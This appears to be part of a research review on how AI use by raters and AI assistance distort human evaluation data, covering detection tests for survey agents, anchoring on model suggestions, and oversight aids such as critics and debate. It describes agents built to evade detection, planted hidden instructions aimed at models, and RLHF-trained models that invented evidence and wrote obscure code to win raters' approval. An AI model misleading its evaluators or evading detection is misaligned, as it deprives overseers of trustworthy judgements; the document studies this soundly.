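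Zhang and colleagues provide the best independent check. They first gave 12 detection tests to several AI agents and to 211 people in person, which most earlier work had not done. They dropped some tests because more than 16% of the people failed them, which would have led to false alarms. Five tests remained that nearly all the people passed and many agents failed. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five.

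| Source | Participants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. Even outside Mechanical Turk, these rates are well above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found, probably because the five tests also catch people who paste from a chatbot or look up answers. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source in both studies. Mechanical Turk announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

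The tests also weaken Westwood's claim that agents have made most detection obsolete. Zhang and colleagues expanded his prompt to help agents avoid detection, and the tests still caught every agent that worked without human help. They also caught all six agents that independent experts had designed without seeing the survey. Only an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on the survey avoided detection every time. It cost $6.23 per survey and earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use one to make money. That argument is weaker for benchmarks, because a company that wants its model to rank higher doesn't need to profit from the ratings, and expert rating jobs pay far more than a dollar.

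### What each check catches and misses

Many of the figures on individual checks come from *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted text at least once per open question. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is only 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. They also could not confirm who had really used a model.

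Attention questions catch careless people, including careless people who use chatbots. Among the participants Xu and Malkin flagged, 67.4% passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three chatbots all answered it correctly, so the flagged participants had probably used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. But these questions can't be the only filter, because they may raise the share of agents in the data. If 100 of 1,000 raters are agents and a check removes a fifth of the people but none of the agents, the agents' share rises from 10% to about 12%.

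Text detectors and human readers both look for a model's style. Velutharambath and colleagues found that only 5 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers used automated detectors, and the software becomes much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text. In Xu and Malkin's study, two readers suspected 17.9% of participants, and the behavioural rules also flagged 80% of those. But the readers accepted 11 participants whom the rules had flagged, and Xu and Malkin expect reading to become less useful as models' style becomes harder to recognise. Even after detection, AI answers can stay in the data, as 13.6% of the 44 researchers had kept suspected ones without any special treatment.

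Paste and keystroke logs give stronger evidence, provided that the rule for flagging people is strict enough. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Many may have had innocent reasons. When Veselovsky and colleagues applied their text classifier to summaries containing pasted text, it labelled only 55% as synthetic. Zhang and colleagues' most effective test used a more refined rule, which looked for implausibly fast or uniform typing, too few keystrokes and unnatural pasting. It flagged none of the people tested in person and every agent that ran without human help, except the one whose designer knew the tests. Logs miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, although Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, since it saves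 no time.

The easiest measure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this in their follow-up experiment with 720 Prolific workers. They randomly divided the workers into nine groups, one for each combination of request (none, indirect or direct) and hurdle (none, the abstract shown as an image, or copying and pasting disabled). The direct request and both hurdles significantly reduced AI use. The indirect request, which asked workers to do their best to summarise "in your own words", had no clear effect.

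In Xu and Malkin's study, a request and a promise to comply reduced the flagged share on Prolific from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The request also worked on some commercial agents in a separate test in February 2026. When the survey included the request, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. Google's Gemini agent refused every version of the survey. When the Claude and Perplexity agents finished a survey, they nearly always reported that they were AI. Westwood's program never reported this when asked, so a question about AI use mainly catches agents whose users haven't tried to conceal them.

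Disabling copy and paste makes a chatbot slower to use but also removes the best evidence of its use. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants used a model when they couldn't paste, compared with 83.7% in the basic version. The real drop may be smaller, because the researchers could no longer apply their main detection rules. Keystroke data were missing for 13.7% of participants, who may have altered or disabled the script that blocked pasting.

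Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists the company's requirements, including a phone number from a major US carrier and personal details that match public records. Such rules may explain much of the difference between platforms. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 40.8% of Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, while nobody on Prolific did. But identity checks don't show what a verified person does after logging in. A CAPTCHA, a short test meant to block bots, also provides little information when nearly everyone passes. In the main study that followed the pilot with the 45% figure, only 0.2% of participants failed to get past two CAPTCHAs, which could mean that there were few bots or that the bots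 succeeded.

Vetting workers across studies can reveal patterns that no single study contains, such as an age that changes from one survey to the next. It should also help because a few workers account for most of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions on Prolific. But vetting usually relies on approval ratings, and researchers approve nearly all assisted work. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with approval above 98% and still flagged most of those on Mechanical Turk. Kay (2025) gave Mechanical Turk workers pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". For over 96% of the pairs, workers who agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with the other. Neither attention checks nor recruiting only workers with high reputations solved the problem. Vetting therefore needs information about how people answered, which platforms have but individual evaluators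 usually lack.

Many researchers already use some of these measures. Velutharambath and colleagues found that 93.2% of the 44 researchers had expected AI use before they collected their data, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions. Of those who took precautions, 67.7% warned workers against using models, 61.3% included attention checks and 32.3% disabled copying. All of them still saw AI-written answers, but the figures don't measure how often precautions succeed because they leave out researchers who never saw such answers.

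### When less AI use does not improve the data

Stopping people from using a chatbot doesn't make them do the task carefully. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Veselovsky and colleagues found a milder effect on Prolific, where directly asking workers not to use a model reduced the share of important keywords in their summaries by 5.8%. The researchers suspect workers avoided borrowing phrases from the abstract so they wouldn't look like chatbot users.

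Summaries that the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40.1% of the keywords, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled human, so removing AI text will lower the share of keywords kept even if everyone works honestly. That is a loss for a researcher who wants good summaries, but a researcher studying how people summarise may get a more valid sample, even though the summaries are worse.

The damage to a benchmark depends on what replaces the copied ratings. In the earlier example, people favour system A by 4 points and a model favours B by 10. If raters copy 10% of their ratings from the model, the measured gap falls to 2.6 points. If a ban makes them click at random on those items instead, it falls to 3.6 points. Random clicks do less harm here because they favour neither system. But if the model had agreed with people, the ban would have replaced useful ratings with noise.

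Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Mechanical Turk workers gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed flagged responses, which they take to show that presumed AI responses can shift results. But people who use chatbots on surveys may sincerely consider it acceptable. If some of the flagged responses came from such people, removing them also removed real opinions.

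### Why ratings are the hardest answers to check

Text detectors and keystroke logs are of little use for multiple-choice ratings because the rater types almost nothing. When the question asks which of two replies someone prefers, there is also no correct answer to compare the rating with.

The remaining checks rely mostly on timing, which is a poor guide. Researchers often treat an implausibly fast finish as a sign of AI use, but the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The flagged participants' opinions also differed from the others' on six of nine multiple-choice questions, but Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had supplied those opinions or the participants had clicked carelessly.

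Hidden instructions are more promising. Zhang and colleagues put transparent text in a multiple-choice question, telling any model that read it to pick an unlikely option. On Prolific, adding this test to the two most effective ones raised the flagged share from 2.5% to 6.0%. Seven of the 200 participants had therefore passed both of those tests but chosen the planted option, compared with one of the 211 people tested in person. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some respondents use a model to choose their answers without showing signs of it in their typing. The test works only if the hidden text reaches the model, so it misses a rater who describes the two answers to a chatbot on a phone.

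Evaluators can also ask for a written reason with each rating, as GDPval did, which gives them text to read and keystrokes to log. But the text and keystrokes show only where the explanation came from. A rater may form their own preference and have a chatbot write the explanation, or copy a chatbot's verdict and type a reason by hand.

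## How AI suggestions change the ratings people give

An evaluator who can't keep raters away from chatbots can offer them AI help openly instead. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, suggest that building help into the task might reduce undisclosed AI use, though their experiment didn't test this. With open help, the evaluator at least knows which model made the suggestions and on which items. But a rater who has seen a model's opinion is no longer independent of the model. On tasks that people can also do alone, evaluators can measure this influence by comparing assisted ratings with unassisted ones. (Work that people can't judge without help raises further problems.)

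In the simplest arrangement, the rater accepts or changes a label the model has already filled in. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) shows why this appeals to evaluators. Two people checked a model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 text fragments, and agreed with the model and with each other 70–80% of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers therefore had them review the model's labels on the next 160 fragments. With only two raters and 40 fragments, however, the true drop in agreement could be much larger than the one measured.

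Other arrangements leave the rater more to do. Software may highlight suspected errors in a text, and the rater confirms or deletes the highlights, or adds new ones, before giving a score. Or the rater may get a suggested verdict with reasons, sometimes with sources and a confidence figure.

### Reviewing a model's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when people review a model's labels on a task with no single right answer. The study used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each excerpt, raters chose all the themes that applied from a list of 20, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. In a preliminary test without AI help, agreement between raters was low to medium, depending on the theme.

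The raters were Prolific workers, and each took part in only one condition. A control group saw just the excerpts. Three other groups also saw themes suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. One group saw them as a line of text, another saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, and the third saw the suggested options already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text condition with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, and again with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. In total, 410 workers produced more than 7,000 annotations.

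The suggestions saved no time. Workers spent 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without assistance, 66 with highlighted options and 78 with plain-text suggestions from GPT-4. Some of the increase may come from an extra question asking assisted workers to rate the suggestions. Assisted workers were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They did no better or worse on the two check questions mixed into each worker's task. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone in the preliminary test agreed, so they could catch workers who had stopped reading but not those who followed the model in doubtful cases.

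Most workers followed the model's suggestions. Without help, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for an excerpt, compared with 81–87% with help, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share of suggestions that all five raters accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the options were already highlighted. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

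This changed how common some themes appeared to be in the conversations. Without AI suggestions, a majority of raters found "basing decisions on data" in only 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. With GPT-4's plain-text suggestions, the number rose to 19 and the theme tied for second. A health department using the assisted labels could have drawn the wrong conclusion about why residents got vaccinated.

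AI suggestions also raised the models' measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed themes and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, though neither model's own labels had changed.

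The higher figure may still be accurate, because people can easily overlook a theme on a list of 20 and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no independent answer key, so it could not separate such reminders from anchoring. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted raters, but they could both be right or both be making the same mistake. A human-judgement benchmark, however, is meant to measure how well a model reproduces the judgements people make on their own, and only the 0.47 figure measures that. Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts or people from the communities concerned.

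### How much a model gains from its own suggestions

A short formula shows where the inflation comes from. Let A be the raw agreement between a model and raters who work alone. Suppose that assisted raters adopt the model's suggestion on a share a of the items, whatever it says, and judge the rest as they would have done alone. They agree with the model on every adopted item and on a fraction A of the others, so

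measured agreement = a + (1 − a)·A.

The model judge in the earlier 100-answer example agreed with the human on 82% of answers. If the human had adopted its suggestion on 30% of the answers, measured agreement would be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.874, or about 87%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would also be inflated, rising from 0.53 to about 0.65 if the adopted suggestions are spread evenly over the answers.

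A model's agreement score rises by a·(1 − A), where a is the rate at which raters adopt its suggestions and A is the rate at which they would agree with it unaided. The score can rise only on items where people would otherwise have disagreed with the model, so weak models gain the most. At 30% adoption, a model with 60% unaided agreement gains 12 points, while one with 95% gains 1.5.

Assistance can also make a worse model rank first. Suppose a second model agrees with unassisted raters 86% of the time and with the first model 85% of the time. If only the first model makes suggestions, the second model's measured agreement is 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.86, or about 86%. That is just below the first model's 87%, even though the second model reproduces human judgement better.

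An evaluator can estimate the adoption rate by turning the formula around:

a = (measured agreement − A) / (1 − A).

Applying it to the results of Schroeder and colleagues implies that assisted majorities accepted roughly 68–78% of the suggestions that unassisted majorities had turned down. This range is for groups of five raters, and the rate for individuals could be quite different.

Majority votes don't protect against this effect and can make it worse. If each of five raters independently makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, the majority makes it only 6% of the time. If a shared suggestion raises the individual rate to 60%, the majority makes the mistake 68% of the time.

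The formula does not show how much of the added agreement is error. Real raters pay some attention to what a suggestion says, and some of the suggestions they adopt will correct the raters' oversights.

### A case where help was worthwhile

Zouhar and colleagues found good reasons to give raters AI assistance when they judge machine translation. They started from the unassisted method in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). A rater marks each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error and then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a tool based on GPT-4 marks errors in advance. It tends to mark too many, because deleting a false alarm takes less time than searching for a missed error. The rater edits the marks and then chooses a score with no suggestion from the tool.

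Twenty-one professional translators used the assisted version on 13 German translations of each of 207 short English passages. Twelve of the translations came from machine translation systems and one from a human. The table compares the two methods. Its last two rows refer to translations that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
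| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with the same rater's scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Rater marked the damage | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored below the intact one | 86% | 76% |

The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the software supplied most of the marks, and the time per passage fell by only about 10%. Skipping the passages in which GPT-4 found no errors, almost a quarter of the total, would save more time. Giving these passages a perfect score would have changed the order of only one pair of systems. Raters had left 88% of them unmarked, which suggests that GPT-4 missed little. But the raters had already seen that GPT-4 marked nothing, and this may have influenced them.

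The higher agreement between raters is weak evidence of quality, because both raters saw the same marks. The assisted scores for individual passages were also closer to a separate set of expert annotations, which is stronger evidence. Anchoring on false marks would be unlikely to have that effect, so at least some of the marks must have pointed to real problems.

To test for anchoring, Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense into some translations without marking it as an error. One sentence about postponing a meeting ended in "squirrels are never". Raters who relied entirely on the marks would have missed the damage, yet assisted raters marked it more often than unassisted ones did. They also edited as much at the end of their work as at the beginning, and became warier after a damaged passage, accepting 73% of the software's marks in the next document, compared with 84% in the one before.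 Zouhar and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was low. But assisted raters were also less likely to give the damaged version a lower score (last row of the table), which is less reassuring. The test covers only errors the software missed, so it doesn't show how often raters accepted incorrect marks.

Average scores fell by five points, probably because the marks drew attention to faults. This would not affect the ranking if every system lost the same amount, but the assisted raters and the marking software both ranked a translation system based on GPT-4 first. That system may have been the best. However, Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method favours systems built on the model that supplies the marks, and they suggest using two different models for marking.

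### Showing evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. Prolific workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. One group worked without the assistant. Nine other groups each saw a different selection from its output, which included search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working alone judged 69.3% correctly.

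Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved raters' accuracy, to 73.3%. When the assistant's own verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, even though they never saw the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the assistant was right (86%) but significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the anchoring. A verdict with a confidence figure also misled raters. Having the assistant argue for both opposing verdicts neither helped nor harmed them.

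The overall gain from evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and with that many comparisons, one could reach their p-value of 0.023 by chance. The gain also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and raters who saw the full output, with verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those working alone.

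These experiments had an answer key, which a preference test lacks. In a preference test, an evaluator could still offer something like evidence, such as a list of the differences between two answers that doesn't say which is better. But the choice of differences could steer the rater, and so could an assistant's choice of quotations.

### Measuring and reducing anchoring

Researchers can plant wrong suggestions to measure how often raters accept them. For *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators review error marks without telling them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. The translators kept more than 80% of their own earlier marks, 62–67% of a colleague's and about 48% of those from automatic systems. Riley and colleagues then added false marks at random places where three earlier raters had found no errors.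 On average, the translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in English–German ones.

If we treat these percentages as adoption rates, the formula turns a true agreement of 82% into about 84% and 86%. These figures are probably too low for real suggestions, because a randomly placed false mark is easier to reject than a plausible mistake. Translators also differed widely. The median translator kept 8.8% and 13.5% of the false marks in the two language pairs, while one kept 78.8%. An evaluator can use planted errors to find such raters and retrain or exclude them.

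Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted more plausible mistakes. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand. Workers caught 82% of the errors that resembled misspellings, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Anchoring may explain some of the missed errors, but workers who didn't understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without suggestions. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group working without suggestions.

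Their experiment also tested ways to make raters more careful. Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. The wariness that Zouhar and colleagues observed after a damaged passage may therefore wear off quickly. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either.

Workers let more errors through when they had to supply the correct figure for every suggestion they rejected. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy did not fall. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. People with a favourable view of AI also missed more errors than sceptics. An AI company that uses its own enthusiastic staff as raters could therefore get more anchoring than these averages.

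Asking raters to judge each item before they see the AI's suggestion addresses anchoring more directly. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. The evaluator also gets two ratings for each item. The first can serve as the human score, and the difference between the two shows how far the suggestion moved the rater. But raters who know that help is coming may put little effort into the first rating, and after dozens of items they may have absorbed the model's standards.

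Some changes between the two ratings come from taking a second look rather than from the suggestion. When Riley and colleagues had translators review their own earlier error marks without AI, the translators added 30–41% more marks, and their marks agreed better with those of other raters. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need some raters to review their first answer without a suggestion.

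Two ratings take longer than one, but evaluators often lose little time. The translators in that study worked only 2–12% faster with automatic marks. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) also reports only a small time saving when people used machine suggestions to label the meaning of sentences, though the suggestions there led to more varied labels.

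A randomly chosen unassisted group gives the clearest measurement of the total effect because it provides the value of A in the formula. Without their control group, Schroeder and colleagues would have had only the 0.79 for GPT-4 and no sign that anything was wrong. Both raters and items have to be chosen at random, since a difference could otherwise reflect easier items or better raters.

The unassisted group also has to be large enough. Suppose an evaluator collects 2,000 independent ratings and wants to detect the rise from 82% to 87.4% in the example above. If 200 of the ratings are unassisted, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, and the rise would just miss conventional statistical significance. If 400 are unassisted, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and the rise would usually be detectable.

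An unassisted group works best together with planted errors, because on its own it can't show whether the suggestions corrected raters or misled them. Evaluators also have to keep collecting unassisted ratings for as long as the evaluation runs. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, evidence that had helped raters in one round stopped helping once they had more practice, and an evaluator who had collected unassisted ratings only in the first round would not have noticed. Evaluators should also use the unassisted ratings to score the model that made the suggestions, and for any statistical correction that requires human labels to be independent of that model.

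## Judging work that raters cannot assess unaided

Comparing assisted ratings with unassisted ones, as in the experiments above, is informative only if people can judge the items unaided. A rater who can't follow a mathematical proof, or who has three minutes for a document that takes half an hour to read, can only judge how convincing it looks. No AI assistant influences these ratings, but they may favour whichever system writes more persuasively.

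At least one large developer has reportedly asked raters to judge work outside their expertise. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors who evaluated Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. The contractors were previously told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, for example in coding or maths. Under new instructions, they could no longer skip specialised prompts and had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note their lack of knowledge. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms.

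That is a fair defence of a formatting score, since a layperson can tell whether a medical answer is clearly laid out. But if an evaluator averages these ratings into one quality score, a well-formatted answer that includes a dangerous dose can score higher than a correct but poorly formatted one. Google could use the contractors' notes to keep the two kinds of rating separate.

### More approval without more correct answers

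*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgements of model output with known answers on two tasks. In the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The answer key came from people without a time limit. In the programming task, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on tests of their own. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

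The raters judged each model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, each to get high scores from a different automatic scorer. One scorer was based on human ratings of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because their raters also tended to write a few simple tests.

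| | Reading (ratings of similar arguments) | Reading (Arena votes) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, and in the first the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The raters had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which some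 of the faulty programs passed.

This violates the condition that raters' errors must not favour one system. Suppose two systems each solve half of their problems, and raters pass 80% of the correct programs from both. Suppose raters also pass 29.6% of the first system's faulty programs and 47.9% of the second's, as in the programming experiment. Overall, they then pass 55% of the first system's programs and 64% of the second's, although the two systems are equally good.

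### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. The software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The automatic scorer was not given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. In reruns with the original code, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

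Chandna and colleagues also gave both the model and the scorer the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. In this setup, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the Arena version of the reading task and did not repeat the experiment with human raters. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

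Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the scorer because people with little time can't check long documents either. The second argument is only partly convincing, because their own raters, unlike the scorer, had the story and could look something up.

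The critique makes the study poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems tuned on users' feedback. Whatever caused the models to write this way, raters approved many more wrong answers from one version than from the other, and an evaluator with only the ratings would have reported progress.

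### Critiques written by models

If raters miss errors because they lack time or knowledge, a model that points out possible errors could help. In an early experiment, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters who saw a model's criticisms of an answer found more faults in about the same time. Most of the additional faults were minor, but some were serious. The raters edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used, and they gave the answers lower scores. Lower scores are not necessarily more accurate, however, and raters who copy a model's criticisms will list more faults whether or not the criticisms are justified.

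Planting errors avoids this problem. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared critiques of the altered code and recorded any invented bugs or trivial complaints. According to Jain and colleagues, the resulting model, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

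Recent AI critics can compete with specialists on some measures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that in this study OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human review. But its individual criticisms were correct less often, and AI reviews resembled one another far more than human reviews did. A rater who can't check the criticisms won't know which to ignore, and a second AI critic may only repeat the first.

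Finding real mistakes is harder than writing a plausible review. The same survey describes SPOT, a 2025 collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. No model found more than 21.1% of them, and no more than 6.1% of any model's reports matched a confirmed error. Some of the other reports may have been real errors that nobody had confirmed, and newer models may do better. But a rater using these models would have had to sort through about 15 other reports for each one that matched a confirmed error.

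A shared critique may also raise agreement between raters, as shared error marks did in the translation experiment. In a test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI critique rated a conference submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to prove an effect.

### Debates before a human judge

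Debate is meant to protect the rater from a single persuasive assistant. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a person reads the exchange and picks one. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer they have chosen, and that answer is wrong half the time.

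A short formula shows why a persuasive consultant is dangerous. If the judge accepts correct advice with probability c and wrong advice with probability w, the judge's accuracy in a consultancy experiment is

accuracy = ½·c + ½·(1 − w) = ½ + ½·(c − w).

Suppose a consultant gives correct advice half the time. A judge who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice is right 60% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 90% and 80%, the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. *Confirmation bias (2025)* describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh test, because real assistants are usually right more than half the time.

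Early results for debate were mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help judges in 2022. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Many of the judges' errors in those human consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In later experiments with model judges, where the debaters no longer had access to hidden information, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

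Carro and colleagues ran the newest experiments with human judges, involving 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science or technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Those in the debate group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

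The contrast is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct, and random guessing after the debate would have brought it to 50%. The percentages imply roughly 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

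Carro and colleagues also combined judges' answers after the debate, giving more confident judges more weight, and reached 65.3% accuracy. Among people who had read a debate on the same statement, 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61.3% of all answers. An evaluator could keep only confident judgements, but the remaining items would probably be the easier ones, and the score would no longer describe the whole test.

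### Experts with and without ChatGPT

The raters in these experiments were mostly laypeople. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested researchers on work close to their own. They randomly assigned 288 participants to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science study. The teams had to reproduce selected results from the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose further checks. The organisers had already found errors in some of the studies and kept them secret, so they had a partial answer key.

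Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams could not read the article, data or code and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Average minutes to reproduce the results | 82 | 93 | 180 |

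ChatGPT made no significant difference to how often or how fast teams reproduced the results, although members of the assisted teams later said that it had sped up their work. The assisted teams found significantly fewer major errors than the human-only teams, a harm that an evaluator who checked only the reproduction rate would have missed.

The finding about major errors is somewhat uncertain. Results varied widely between teams, and teams with ChatGPT missed only about four percentage points more of the known errors than teams without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% for AI-led teams is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. Brodeur and colleagues describe that figure as a lower bound.

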